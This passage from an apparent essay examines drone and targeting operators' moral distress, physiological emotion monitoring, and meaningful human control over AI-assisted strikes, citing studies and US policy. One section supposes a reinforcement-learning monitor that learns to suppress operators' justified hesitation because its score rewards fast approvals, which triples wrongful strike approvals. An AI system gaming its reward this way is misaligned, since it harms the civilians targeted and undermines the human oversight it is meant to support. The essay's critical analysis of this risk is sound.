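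Another veteran prepared weather forecasts for air strikes and often saw photographs of the target, sometimes with children playing or a dog lying there, a few hours before bombs might fall. A forecaster doesn't choose the target or release the weapon, and in Faas and colleagues' terms has only a weak causal link to the deaths. So a person can have a small part in a killing and still be deeply distressed by it, which is one reason not to treat ratings of responsibility as a measure of distress.

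Twenty-five interviews can't show how common such experiences are. Surveys of US Air Force drone crews have put PTSD at roughly one person in twenty, lower than most figures for troops back from ground combat. This is some evidence that distance protects operators, but PTSD is the wrong measure of moral distress. As Brouwers explains, PTSD arises from fear in life-threatening situations, whereas moral injury does not. Crews on a base in Nevada are safe from the people they watch, so their rate of PTSD should be low even if many of them are tormented by what they have done.

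Drone crews and Lavender officers worked at a similar distance from their victims, but they differed in how long they looked and what they saw afterwards. A crew may follow one man for weeks, see his children and then watch people collect the remains, while an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may never learn who was in the house. This suggests that speed and abstraction protect operators from moral distress more than distance does, although no study has compared the two groups directly, and they served in different armies and wars.

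An AI system could therefore raise or lower distress. Software that watches the video for the analyst and shows her only a score would remove most of what might upset her. Software that finds the truck sooner and leaves her an hour to watch it would expose her to more of it. If an AI system tripled the number of strikes she approved in a week, her total distress might rise even if each strike troubled her less.

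### Refusing, reporting and learning

Brouwers thinks that veterans' pain shows "their conscience is functioning well". She treats moral distress as a healthy response and a sign that someone is aware of their obligations, not as an injury to cure. She may well be right, but distress can be a fitting response to a wrongful strike without making such strikes less likely. It helps with oversight only if it leads people to refuse an attack, report one or do better next time.

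In the clearest case of refusal in Brouwers's research, a soldier whose vehicle was stuck in a dry riverbed did not carry out an order to kill a 14-year-old boy who had a walkie-talkie. She counts this among the acts of disobedience that veterans look back on positively. Veterans who had carried out orders they already doubted still felt very negatively about them. This is consistent with conscience playing a role in refusal, but it is unknown how many soldiers felt just as bad and fired anyway.

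Distress can also come from holding fire. Another veteran still wonders whether he should have shot, and what happened to a woman because he didn't act. A third, the only woman in her unit in Bosnia, said her worst experience was a reprimand for a coloured hair tie. An oversight system that treated distress as a warning of unlawful killing would flag all three cases and would need another way to tell them apart.

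The definition of moral distress also complicates the idea that it can act as a check on killing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton, who coined the term in 1984 while writing about nurses, defined it as knowing the right thing to do while institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to do. On that narrow definition, people feel moral distress when refusal is already blocked, so it would be better evidence that a check had failed than a means of making it work. The broader sense of the term can include distress that people feel while they are still able to refuse.

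Moral distress seems less likely to arrive in time to prevent a killing when the killing is remote. Grossman reports almost no refusals at long range, and the officer who heard families in their homes approved hundreds of strikes. But refusals in these settings also leave few traces. An analyst who quietly asks for another source has not disobeyed anyone, so historians will not count her request as a refusal.

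Distress has a better record of getting people to talk afterwards. Some of the soldiers in *NAZA* believed they had taken part in serious crimes and wanted the Israeli public to face them. Arab News' *The IDF whistleblower testimonies appearing to confirm claims of Israeli war crimes* describes another film, *Breaking Ranks*, in which soldiers report killings of civilians on the ground. One of them says people in Gaza could look suspicious for walking too fast or too slowly, which shows that troops can suspect almost anyone without AI. But several of the *NAZA* soldiers took months to agree to speak, and some spoke out of pride in their work. Their accounts came too late to save the people in the houses, and soldiers whose distress silenced them would not appear in either film.

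To learn from a bad feeling, an operator has to find out what went wrong and then be in a position to decide differently. An officer who never hears who died can't learn from the deaths. An officer who knows and can't bear it may leave, and a replacement will start without that knowledge.

### Should oversight depend on people being harmed?

Even if distress prevented some wrongful strikes, an armed force would be using its members' suffering as a safety device. Most people would object to a factory that relied on workers' burns to find out which machines were too hot. Brouwers, drawing on the philosopher Nancy Sherman, holds that society shares moral responsibility for what soldiers do and can't simply delegate it to them. She adds that their suffering draws attention to the nameless victims of war, who would be overlooked if society cared only for veterans.

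Ordinary procedures can do some of what distress is supposed to do, without hurting anyone. Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall, than people who did not. In Iraq, soldiers were much more willing to report a comrade after a film discussion of about an hour. In the truck example, a rule could require a second source whenever a new passenger gets in, whether the analyst is uneasy, calm or exhausted.

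The people who write rules can't foresee every wrong, so somebody has to notice when a strike that satisfies the procedure is still indefensible, and care enough to stop it. It is hard to imagine a person incapable of moral distress doing this. The objection rules out relying on lasting harm, but distress can be separated from lasting harm to some extent. A minute of distress before the strike can save the passenger. Distress that lasts for ten years afterwards comes too late for that, though it may still move someone to testify.

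Brouwers found that veterans had better memories of situations in which they were free to decide. If that freedom was the cause, giving operators real authority to delay or refuse would make their distress more useful to others and less damaging to themselves. But resilient people may also have found it easier to take such freedom, and her sample is too small to tell. A moral buffer could have the opposite effect, because an officer who felt little during 20 seconds of approval may feel a great deal once he has had time to think about who was in the house.

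## Could a machine watch an operator's emotions and respond well?

An operator who is too frightened to judge a target well may not realize it or may not say so. Researchers have proposed machines that would detect such states and intervene. Working versions exist in simulators, and to a lesser extent in aircraft, but they mostly measure how busy or stressed people are. Nobody has shown that a machine can distinguish harmful stress from useful unease, which it would also need to do during a strike.

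### From heartbeat to response

For the analyst watching the truck, monitoring might work like this:

1. Sensors record her body. A chest strap picks up her heartbeat, and a wristband measures her skin conductance. A headset can add EEG, a microphone the pitch of her voice and the pauses between her words, and a camera her facial expression.
2. Software cuts the recordings into short stretches and calculates a set of numbers for each, such as her average heart rate and how often her skin conductance jumped.
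3. A model turns these numbers into an estimate, say an 80% chance that she is under severe stress. It has learned to do this from earlier recordings, usually of people who also rated their own state.
4. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system responds. It might alert her or her supervisor, simplify her display, tell her to rest, give the truck to a colleague or switch on a calming current.

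The same physiological reading can mean different things at different moments. *Importance of mental readiness in highly stressful professions* (Ćosić, Kopilaš and Jovanović, 2025) gives the example of a pilot's raised heart rate, which is normal during take-off and landing but could be a sign of stress or overload in steady flight. A monitoring system therefore needs data on what the aircraft is doing.

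To interpret a jump in the analyst's heart rate, monitoring software would need to detect what had changed on her screen, such as a small passenger getting into the truck. But software that could do that could prompt a second look without monitoring her.

### Thirty-five pilots in a Cessna

One of the most realistic tests so far took place in light aircraft. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) fitted 35 pilots with a chest strap and a wristband. Each pilot flew a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing with an instructor, and rated their stress and workload from 0 to 10 after each one.

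Some people give high ratings to everything, and some manoeuvres are stressful for everyone. To remove both effects, the researchers calculated

rating − pilot's own average − other pilots' average for that manoeuvre + other pilots' overall average.

A positive result counted as high stress and a negative one as low. Suppose a pilot rates her stress at 7 during the stall and averages 6 over the whole flight, while the other pilots average 5.3 for the stall and 4.6 overall. Her result is 7 − 6 − 5.3 + 4.6 = 0.3, which counts as high. A pilot who reported 9 for every manoeuvre would get 9 − 9 − 5.3 + 4.6 = −0.7 for the stall, which counts as low. The method is reasonable for studying changes within a flight, but it would not teach a model to recognize a pilot who was highly stressed throughout.

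The researchers scored their models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both misses and false alarms, and gives equal weight to high and low stress. Guessing would score about 0.5. For pilots whose data was not used in training, the best reliable scores were 0.607 for stress and 0.598 for workload. They rose to 0.853 and 0.791 when the training data included other data from the same pilot.

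The higher scores probably overstate how well the software performed. It analysed overlapping 30-second stretches, so the same seconds could appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers instead tested it on a whole manoeuvre left out of training, the results became unstable, though that left only three manoeuvres to train on. The method also needed each pilot's ratings for the whole flight, so it could not have worked in real time. Xu and colleagues think its most plausible near-term use is debriefing pilots after they land.

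Models have done better in some simulators. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* reviews a model that detected workload from EEG with 82.6% accuracy in pilots who were not in its training data. Another model classified the EEG of seven pilots as showing fatigue, high workload, distraction or a normal state, with 75% accuracy.

Other simulator results are much worse. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots who reported increasing mental effort as a simulated mission went on. Measures of their brain, heart and skin explained only 2.2% of the variation in the effort they reported. The parts of the mission may have been too similar for the sensors to distinguish, but operators' shifts may also consist of similar tasks.

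When a pilot is busy, the brain's reaction to an occasional odd sound becomes weaker and slower. *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* reports that NASA researchers used reactions of this kind to guide automation during simulated missions, which improved safety and performance. This is good evidence that a machine can usefully take over some tasks from a busy pilot, but it doesn't show that a machine can judge whether someone's fear or doubt is justified.

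### Bracelets, watches and rings

Chinese and American forces have both given troops wearable sensors. Defense One's *China Gears Up for Cognitive Warfare* (2023) cites reports in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that a growing number of units give every soldier a sensor bracelet. The bracelets provide physiological data in real time, and the system can send a counsellor to a soldier who seems to need one. It also reportedly records soldiers' faces, assesses their psychological state and archives the results. PLA Daily has an interest in presenting the system as a success, and its claims are not evidence that the assessments are accurate.

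In 2020, a Pentagon innovation unit helped equip about 8,500 American soldiers with a watch and a ring to monitor their health, Defense One reports. US Air Force researchers later asked companies for devices that would measure stress hormones in the fluid between cells. The US Army hoped data from wearable devices would help it design better training. None of these accounts describes a monitor that affects whether an operator may approve a strike.

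*Assessment of the activities physiological cost of the defense forces officers* followed five senior Ukrainian officers with a miniature heart monitor, starting two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. One officer's score for general functioning fell from about 85 to 65 within a week, stayed there for another week, and then recovered to about 80. A commander could use such a trend to decide who needs rest, but could learn little from it about an officer's state in a given minute.

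Faster monitoring in the field is still difficult. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, a review from August 2026, finds that signal quality from wearable sensors limits their real-time use by armed forces. An analyst at a desk would be easier to measure than a soldier on the move, because she sits still near a power supply.

### Proposals for watching decision-makers

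Ćosić and colleagues propose a much more ambitious system for monitoring soldiers, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in stressful jobs. It would combine many body signals with information about the task and the person's performance, and would keep retraining its models on new data. It could raise an alarm or intervene in real time "to maintain peak performance". They also hope it would identify people who need therapy or preventive training before they become ill. Their article reviews other research and does not test a complete system.

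*War, emotions, mental health, and artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposes using AI to identify a population's dominant emotions from online posts, then making those emotions more positive through computerized therapy and emotional public messages. Because language models make mistakes, the researchers want human experts to stay involved permanently. The paper is about civilians in countries at war and gives no evidence about operators.

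A decision aid could also monitor the person using it. Tretter (2024), in *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities?*, suggests that such an aid could warn a military decision-maker whose emotions seemed likely to impair her judgment. If a warning was not enough, it could recommend a pause or a temporary handover to someone else. Margondai, Vonahlefeldt and colleagues (2025) have simulated a related idea, in which AI agents adjust defence operators' workload according to their stress.

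These proposals mostly treat strong emotion as the danger. Van Diggelen and colleagues instead want designers to provide "emotional support" that keeps everyone in the decision chain appropriately involved. A monitor built for that purpose would have to respond to numbness as well as panic. For example, if an operator's pulse never changed while she approved forty strikes, the monitor might show her the video along with the match score. Tretter also thinks an aid could check whether people are involved enough.

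### What the signals can't distinguish

A racing heart shows that the body is aroused but not why, because fear, anger, excitement and hard mental work can all cause it. Ćosić and colleagues acknowledge that stress and workload are sometimes hard to tell apart. A frown can likewise mean anger or concentration, and a frightened officer may keep a straight face because subordinates are watching. Some psychologists therefore doubt that emotions have reliable signatures in the face or body.

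In the Cessna experiment, the models did better than chance even with pilots they hadn't been trained on, which suggests that the signals carry some information. But the models predicted how much stress pilots reported, not which emotion they felt or whether it impaired their flying. Operators who feared for their careers might also understate their distress, and a model trained on their ratings would then underestimate it.

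People also differ in how they respond. Among 20 experienced F-35 pilots in a study that Chan and colleagues review, 35% showed no measurable flight-related rise in the stress hormone cortisol. Pilots with more flight hours tended to have less cortisol before a flight, perhaps because they had become used to flying. A reading that is ordinary for a novice could therefore be a warning sign for a veteran. Camera-based emotion-recognition systems are also often less accurate for women, older people and people who are not white, as Tretter notes.

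Comparing people with their own normal readings would help, but Chan and colleagues argue that a monitor must also distinguish a proportionate reaction from harmful strain, and that researchers should test it against independent outcomes such as error rates. They found no measure that meets their full standard in pilots of the newest fighters. They consider AI systems that combine several signals promising in experiments but far from ready for safety-critical use.

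Even a perfect fear detector would not show whether the analyst was worried about the passenger or about her supervisor.

### When most alerts are wrong

A monitor can make few errors in each condition and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alert. Suppose an armed force divides operators' shifts into ten-minute watch periods, and stress impairs their judgment in 5% of them. The detector catches 80% of those periods and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 periods, the results would be:

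| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Impairing stress (50 periods) | 40 | 10 |
| No impairing stress (950 periods) | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or about 30%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because periods without impairing stress are 19 times as common as periods with it.

If each alert switches on a calming current, operators who don't need calming receive it 95 times. This may not harm some of them, but a detector that responds to bodily arousal would probably give more false alarms when something on the screen was worrying. Suppose operators have well-founded unease in 50 of the 950 unimpaired periods, and the detector gives an alert in 30 of those. The other 900 periods produce the remaining 65 false alarms. The current then calms well-founded unease 30 times and impairing stress 40 times. The detector's overall accuracy is unchanged, so an ordinary test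 would not reveal the problem.

Current detectors may do worse than this example assumes. If the Cessna models' score of about 0.6 meant that they were right 60% of the time in both conditions, they would catch 30 of the 50 stressed periods and give 380 false alarms, so only about 7% of their alerts would be right. With the more generous personal score of 0.85, about 23% would be right. Severe stress might be easier to detect than the moderate changes in that study, so these figures are only a rough guide.

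A stricter threshold would make a larger share of alerts correct but miss more impaired periods. If it cut false alarms to 2% and detection to 50%, 25 of 44 alerts would be correct. The share also depends on how common impairment is where the detector is used. In heavy fighting, where stress might impair judgment in 20% of periods, the original detector would be correct in 160 of 240 alerts, or 67%. A device that performed well in a combat exercise could therefore give mostly false alarms on a quiet night shift.

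An operator can also judge badly without triggering an alert. A calm analyst who trusts a wrong match, for example, would show no emotional sign of the mistake.

### Calming the operator or slowing the attack

In response to the same alert, one system could calm the analyst and let the strike go ahead on schedule, while another could pause the strike or have a second person look at the truck while the analyst keeps her power to refuse.

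If the alert is right, either response might help. Calming her could let her read the picture properly, and the finding that anxious police officers shot more surrendering suspects gives this some support. A second person could protect the passenger even if she remained too frightened to think. If the alert is wrong, a needless pause wastes time, but needless calming may remove the only reason anyone had to check.

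Pausing could take a modest amount of time on average. If a second person spent five minutes on each of the 135 alerts, the reviews would take about 11 hours for every 167 hours of watch. But five minutes is too long when the truck is one minute from a town. If waiting would let an attacker kill people, a false alarm could be as deadly as a mistaken strike. Commanders would need to decide in advance which strikes can wait and what happens when no second person is available.

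Pausing the operator must also mean pausing the weapon. If she is supervising a system that attacks unless she intervenes, sending her to rest would remove the person who could stop it. The system would have to hold fire until someone replaced her. With a missile-defence battery, even this could be dangerous, because an attack during the pause could kill the people it protects.

A second person helps most when they know what worried the first. A colleague who is told only that the analyst is stressed may dismiss her doubts. Tretter warns that when people disagree with an emotion-reading aid, others may blame their decision on their emotional state, which could discourage them from disagreeing. It would be better to pass on her question about the passenger and leave out her heart rate.

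The reading could also point to something in the scene. In *China's IoS*, Laje and Taylor describe a proposal by researchers in Shenyang to combine soldiers' physiological data with their locations and information about their surroundings. The researchers expect this to help identify emergencies, because complex events often cause strong bodily reactions. In the truck example, a sudden reaction in the analyst could mark that moment in the video for someone else to examine. The system would then treat her unease as a clue rather than a malfunction, though the sensors would still produce many false clues.

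The case for calming an operator is stronger between attacks. A breathing exercise or a night's sleep can help her recover without weakening her response to a particular target. Calming may also be the best option for a pilot under fire, who can't hand over the controls or wait for advice.

### How software could learn to suppress hesitation

A monitor could suppress an operator's doubt even if its designers did not intend it to. No published case shows this happening in a targeting system, but it could result from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the highest score. If the score rewards fast approvals, the program could learn to discourage hesitation even when the operator is right to hesitate.

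Suppose a monitor can switch on a calming current when an operator hesitates. It earns one point for each approval and loses 0.01 points for each second the operator takes. Without the current, operators approve 80 of 100 proposals and take 50 seconds on average, so the monitor earns an average of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 points per proposal. With the current, they approve 90 and take 40 seconds, which raises the average to 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 points, so the monitor learns to use the current.

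Suppose 15 of the 100 proposals are wrong. Without the current, operators reject 12 of the wrong proposals and 8 good ones. With it, they reject 6 wrong proposals and 4 good ones. The monitor's score improves, but the number of wrong proposals approved triples from 3 to 9.

Subtracting five points for each wrongful approval would reverse the result. The score would be 0.15 without the current and 0.05 with it, so the monitor would learn to leave the current off. But someone would have to find out which approvals were wrongful, which in war may take months or never happen. The software can count approvals and seconds immediately.

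The definition of good performance could introduce a similar bias. Ćosić and colleagues would compare a person's actual performance with the ideal or expected performance, and decision-making speed is one of their measures. They also list loss of confidence, along with fatigue and disorientation, among conditions that can impair decisions. This standard makes sense for a pilot who must react at once to an engine failure. But for an analyst who has just noticed a possible child in the truck, losing confidence in the strike may be the correct response, and a model trained on the pilot's standard would count it as a decline.

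## Is human control still meaningful when the human's emotions have been altered?

If a monitor learned to suppress an operator's hesitation, a person would still approve every strike, and an armed force could truthfully say that a human had made each decision. But that human might not have been in control. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about what control requires. They usually call the standard meaningful human control, which means that people must keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. They developed it to limit autonomous weapons, so it deals mostly with machines that take over too much of the human's role. It offers less guidance on a person who still makes the decision after a machine has changed how she feels about it.

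### From a phrase to a set of conditions

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with a series of papers that began in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. The phrase spread partly because people could understand it without technical knowledge, and partly because governments that disagreed could interpret it differently.

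It also let them set aside a dispute about what makes a weapon autonomous. The British defence ministry used the word only for machines that understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The Pentagon's definition covered weapons already in service, such as Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars to attack. In 2019, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. They did not agree on how much a responsible person must understand or be able to change.

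Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at the convention's talks, tried to give the phrase some content. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. And someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates that she should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They then list what strengthens human control:

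- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and a person or another system can intervene in time.
- Identifiable people are accountable, and know that they will face consequences.

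Roff and Moyes don't claim that the list is complete, and they think that deciding how much control is enough will be a political choice. They also spread control over time, from the design of a weapon and the training of its users to investigations after its use. Two of their remarks are relevant to emotion, though they don't mention it in either. They want designers to build interfaces for practical users, not ideal users in a laboratory, and practical users get tired and frightened. They also warn that over-confidence in a system can bias a person's judgment.

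They do not define cognitive clarity, and the analyst with the headset shows why a definition matters. On a narrow reading, she has it if she knows what is on the screen and what the weapon will do. She meets that standard because she saw the small passenger and knows what a missile does to a truck. On a broader reading, she must also be aware that the passenger gives her a reason to stop. The headset may have removed that awareness without changing her knowledge of the facts.

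### Responding to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract standard with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and accept that they are morally responsible for its effects.

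If "the system" includes the operator as well as the software and the weapon, researchers could test tracking in a simulator. Suppose they show an analyst 200 trucks that are identical except that half carry an adult passenger and half carry a child. Without the headset, she approves 80 strikes on trucks carrying an adult and 30 on trucks carrying a child. With it, she approves 90 and 75. Her sensitivity to the passenger's age, measured as d′ to allow for her greater readiness to strike overall, falls from about 1.4 to 0.6.

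A second analyst is so anxious that she can barely take in the picture. Without the headset, she approves 60 strikes on trucks with an adult and 50 on trucks with a child. With it, she approves 85 and 20, and her d′ rises from about 0.25 to 1.9. So the tracking condition counts against the headset for the first analyst and in favour of it for the second, although both women end up equally calm. The condition can't show whether 20 approved strikes on trucks carrying children are acceptable, which depends on the law and on what the strikes would achieve.

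The tracing condition is harder to satisfy when the analyst wears a headset, because it requires one person to know enough about both the strike and the device, and that knowledge may be split among several people. The analyst understands the strike but does not know that a current has just removed her unease. The engineer who built the headset understands the current but has never seen the truck, and the commander who issued it may understand neither very well. Researchers have not tested how stimulation affects decisions to use lethal force, so nobody can yet claim to understand the headset's effect on those decisions.

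### Fail-safe, accountability and moral agency

A later analysis, based on the ethics and law of war, gives the human three roles. The first is to act as a fail-safe, catching mistakes that the machine's own safeguards miss. The second is to be accountable for an unlawful attack, since a machine cannot be. The third is to make the decision to kill as a moral agent, because leaving it to a machine would fail to respect the dignity of the person who dies.

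People can serve as a fail-safe even if they are less accurate than machines, because they make different mistakes. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into classifying a turtle as a rifle and a school bus as an ostrich, mistakes that a person would spot at once. Suppose an AI system is wrong about 4 proposals in 100, while an analyst working alone would be wrong about 10. If she would notice 3 of the system's 4 mistakes, her review leaves only one wrongful approval, though she will also reject some good proposals. This is also a reply to Arkin, who compares robots with soldiers but says less about what each might catch in the other's work.

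An emotional change can undermine an operator's role as a fail-safe without making her less accurate on her own. If a headset or display did nothing but incline her to agree with the system, she might catch only one of the system's four mistakes, where she would otherwise have caught three, but a test of her unaided judgment would show nothing wrong.

The role of moral agent is the hardest to assess. Some people would say an analyst who feels nothing about the passenger cannot fully grasp what she is about to do, even if she can state it correctly. The patients with frontal brain damage whom Koenigs and colleagues tested are a partial counterexample, because they rejected every plainly wrong act despite feeling very little guilt. It seems too strong to say they were no longer moral agents, but their different answers in the hard cases suggest that something relevant may have been missing.

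### Three operators approve the same strike

Imagine three women each watch the truck, see the small passenger and approve the strike. All three feel calm and sure of themselves.

The first is the analyst with the headset, whose unease fades without her knowing why. The second wears no device. She was unsure about the driver's face until the decision aid reported a match, which reassured her so much that she stopped looking. The third developed PTSD after surviving a truck bomb, and for years any pickup truck on the screen made her heart race. She finished therapy a year ago, and trucks no longer have this effect, even though nothing acts on her brain during her shift.

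| Test | Calmed by a device | Reassured by a decision aid | Treated for PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and awareness | Knows the facts, but not that a current changed her reaction | Fails if she approved because the aid agreed | Passes |
| Tracking | Better or worse, depending on what her unease was doing | Better or worse, depending on the aid's accuracy and whether it covers the passenger | Probably better than before treatment |
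| Tracing | Doubtful, since no one person understands both the strike and the device | Passes if she or her commander understands the aid's limits | Passes |
| Fail-safe | Weaker if the unease would have made her check | Weaker, because she repeats the aid's mistakes | Probably stronger |
| Accountability | She approved the strike, but full blame may be unfair | She approved it and could have checked | Passes |
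| Moral agency | Open to dispute | Has the capacity, but may not have used it | Passes |

The entries for the treated operator assume that therapy removed her reaction to trucks in general and left her able to react to the passenger. Research on PTSD treatment does not establish this, because it measures symptoms, not decisions about targets.

The tests conflict most sharply over the calmed operator, such as the second analyst from the simulator, whose d′ rose from 0.25 to 1.9. The headset has made her far more responsive to the presence of a child and a much better fail-safe. But she still doesn't know when it intervenes, nobody fully understands its effect, and some people will still doubt that a decision reached this way is hers. Someone who cares most about preventing wrongful deaths would want her to wear it, while someone who thinks that a person must face the decision to kill with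 her own reactions intact would want her to take it off.

The reassured operator presents the opposite problem, because she is easy to hold accountable but may be the worst fail-safe of the three. She had a minute and a video she could replay, and no one had interfered with her brain. Yet she catches only the mistakes she would have caught before the aid reassured her. An armed force that judged control by whether it could name a responsible person would consider her control sufficient. The reassurance might also act as what Cummings calls a moral buffer, leaving her feeling less responsible than the armed force considers her to be.

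Hardly anyone would accept that the operator's treatment ended human control, and none of the tests implies it, so changing an operator's emotions is not enough on its own to end that control. Her case differs from the headset case in several ways at once. She chose the treatment and knows about it, it ended long ago, and it dealt with a reaction that gave her no information about the people in the truck.

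Changing the details shows which of these differences matter. Suppose she had instead received decoded neurofeedback that weakened her response to pictures of injured children, without knowing what the training was for. No device would be acting on her during the strike, but she would be in nearly the same position as the analyst with the headset, so ending the intervention before the shift is not enough. Now suppose she has an implant for depression, which she chose but cannot feel working during the strike. She would do better than the headset wearer on awareness and consent but no better on tracing, since her doctors would not know how the implant affects her assessment of targets.

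None of the tests requires an operator to feel any particular emotion. Roff and Moyes's "awareness" comes closest, but a person who calmly notes that the passenger may be a child would still meet it. There are good reasons not to require a feeling. Some people are naturally calm, and it would be odd to say that they control their weapons less than anxious colleagues do. A rule requiring unease would also be impossible to enforce, because sensors cannot detect what an operator is uneasy about, and it would give commanders a reason to monitor operators' feelings more closely.

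An armed force could apply all these tests and still not find out that it had changed an operator's judgment. To find out, it would have to compare her decisions with and without the intervention, as in the simulation with 200 trucks. This is easy with a headset that the operator can switch off, but after therapy, nobody can test her as she was before treatment.

### Who gets the seconds that a neural link saves?

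A brain-computer interface could affect human control even if it didn't change the operator's emotions. A few seconds to think could be valuable in a nuclear crisis, and in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, Marina Favaro and Elke Schwarz (2022) worry that linking people more directly to machines would shorten the time they have to think between perceiving something and acting on it.

Petrov needed time to compare the satellite warning with the ground radar and to consider why an attacker would send only five missiles. An interface that delivered the warning faster and let him answer by thought would have saved him a little time reading and dialling, but the radar evidence would not have arrived any sooner.

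In principle, an operator could use the time a neural link saves to think. Say the analyst has 60 seconds and uses 10 of them to read the prompt and enter her answer, which leaves 50 for the video. If the link cuts those 10 seconds to 2, she has 58 seconds for the video. But if her commander shortens the deadline to 30 seconds because she can now respond faster, she has only 28. This could realistically happen, because armed forces want such links largely for their speed, and an enemy with similar equipment would push commanders towards the shorter deadline.

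Less time also makes vague unease less useful, because such a feeling can prompt a person to look again only if she has time to notice it and work out what is bothering her. In 28 seconds, the analyst might feel uneasy without realizing that the passenger was the reason. The deadline would then have made her unease useless, even without a current to calm her.

An interface that read an operator's intentions could treat an early inclination as a decision. People often lean towards one answer and then change their minds, and having to press a key gives them a moment to do so. Roff and Moyes's condition of timely intervention would therefore have to cover the time between the operator's first inclination and the system's response.

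### Control or command?

Critics object that "meaningful human control" is too vague to regulate anything. Its vagueness attracted governments, but it also lets each of them claim to comply. Roff and Moyes partly concede this when they describe "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a shared definition. The example of the three operators partly supports the critics, because reasonable versions of the concept lead to different conclusions about the same woman. A treaty that used the phrase without choosing a version would not settle whether she may wear the headset.

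Another objection is that meaningful human control requires more control than soldiers have ever had. An artillery crew cannot see who is standing where its shell will land, and a pilot who fires a homing missile may be unable to call it back. Roff and Moyes list this as an open question because people already have limited control over existing weapons. The objection is fair against anyone who requires full awareness at the moment of impact. It is weaker in the analyst's case because she can see the passenger, and a device that stops her from responding takes away control she would otherwise have.

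Some military researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command". In their view, people govern the use of force mostly through orders, training and limits on targets, places and times, rather than through the operator who carries out the strike. A commander may be responsible for a strike because she decided hours earlier, with time to think, which attacks to allow. If her orders forbid strikes on vehicles with unidentified passengers, they protect the truck even when the analyst's emotions have been altered. This approach also makes it harder for a commander to issue headsets and then blame the analyst for being calm.

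But the passenger got in twenty seconds into the final minute, when the commander may not have been watching. Orders can't cover every such event, so someone has to notice the ones they miss. A commander's emotions are also as open to change as an analyst's. A commander who approves a week's targets after reading a confidently worded AI summary may be as reassured as the second operator, and her decision covers many more strikes.

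### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, pointed out that the 2023 revision kept the 2012 wording of this requirement. Human Rights Watch regards the revision as a missed chance to make the wording less ambiguous.

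Other wordings are similarly open to interpretation. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as The Cove notes. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer limits, and in May 2021 it called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and restrict how armed forces use the rest.

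The US directive has no rule on operators' emotions or on automation bias. Its instruction to minimize "unintended bias" refers to bias in the AI, not to a person's tendency to trust the AI too much. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment and to understand a system's limits. This training could help the reassured operator. For the calmed operator, the relevant provisions require interfaces to give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A headset that intervened without alerting its wearer would plainly conflict with these provisions if it counted as part of a weapon's interface.

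The directive covers only weapon systems, so it might not apply to a headset or a stand-alone program that ranks targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That change would bring the second operator's decision aid more clearly under the directive. The first operator's headset does not select targets, so the change would not obviously bring it under the directive too.

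An operator's state of mind matters more under the directive than its text suggests. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator still selects the targets. The exemption thus depends on that selection being a real decision. Weapons are also judged partly by whether they carry out attacks as commanders and operators intend. This standard addresses the danger of a machine departing from what people want, but if a device changes what the operator wants, the weapon will still meet the standard because the strike will match her altered intentions.

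The president ordered the update in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. The update was due by 3 September, but the government had not published it by late September. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, all of which are properties of machines. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. It also orders a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, but it contains nothing on the condition of the people who use AI.

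A draft defence act might go slightly further than the directive, which requires weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment. A weapon can meet that requirement even if a headset or a fast-moving queue of targets discourages people from exercising it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A duty to ensure that people use their judgment would give a lawyer better grounds to ask what the headset does, though the committee kept the undefined word "appropriate".

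### The UN talks in 2026

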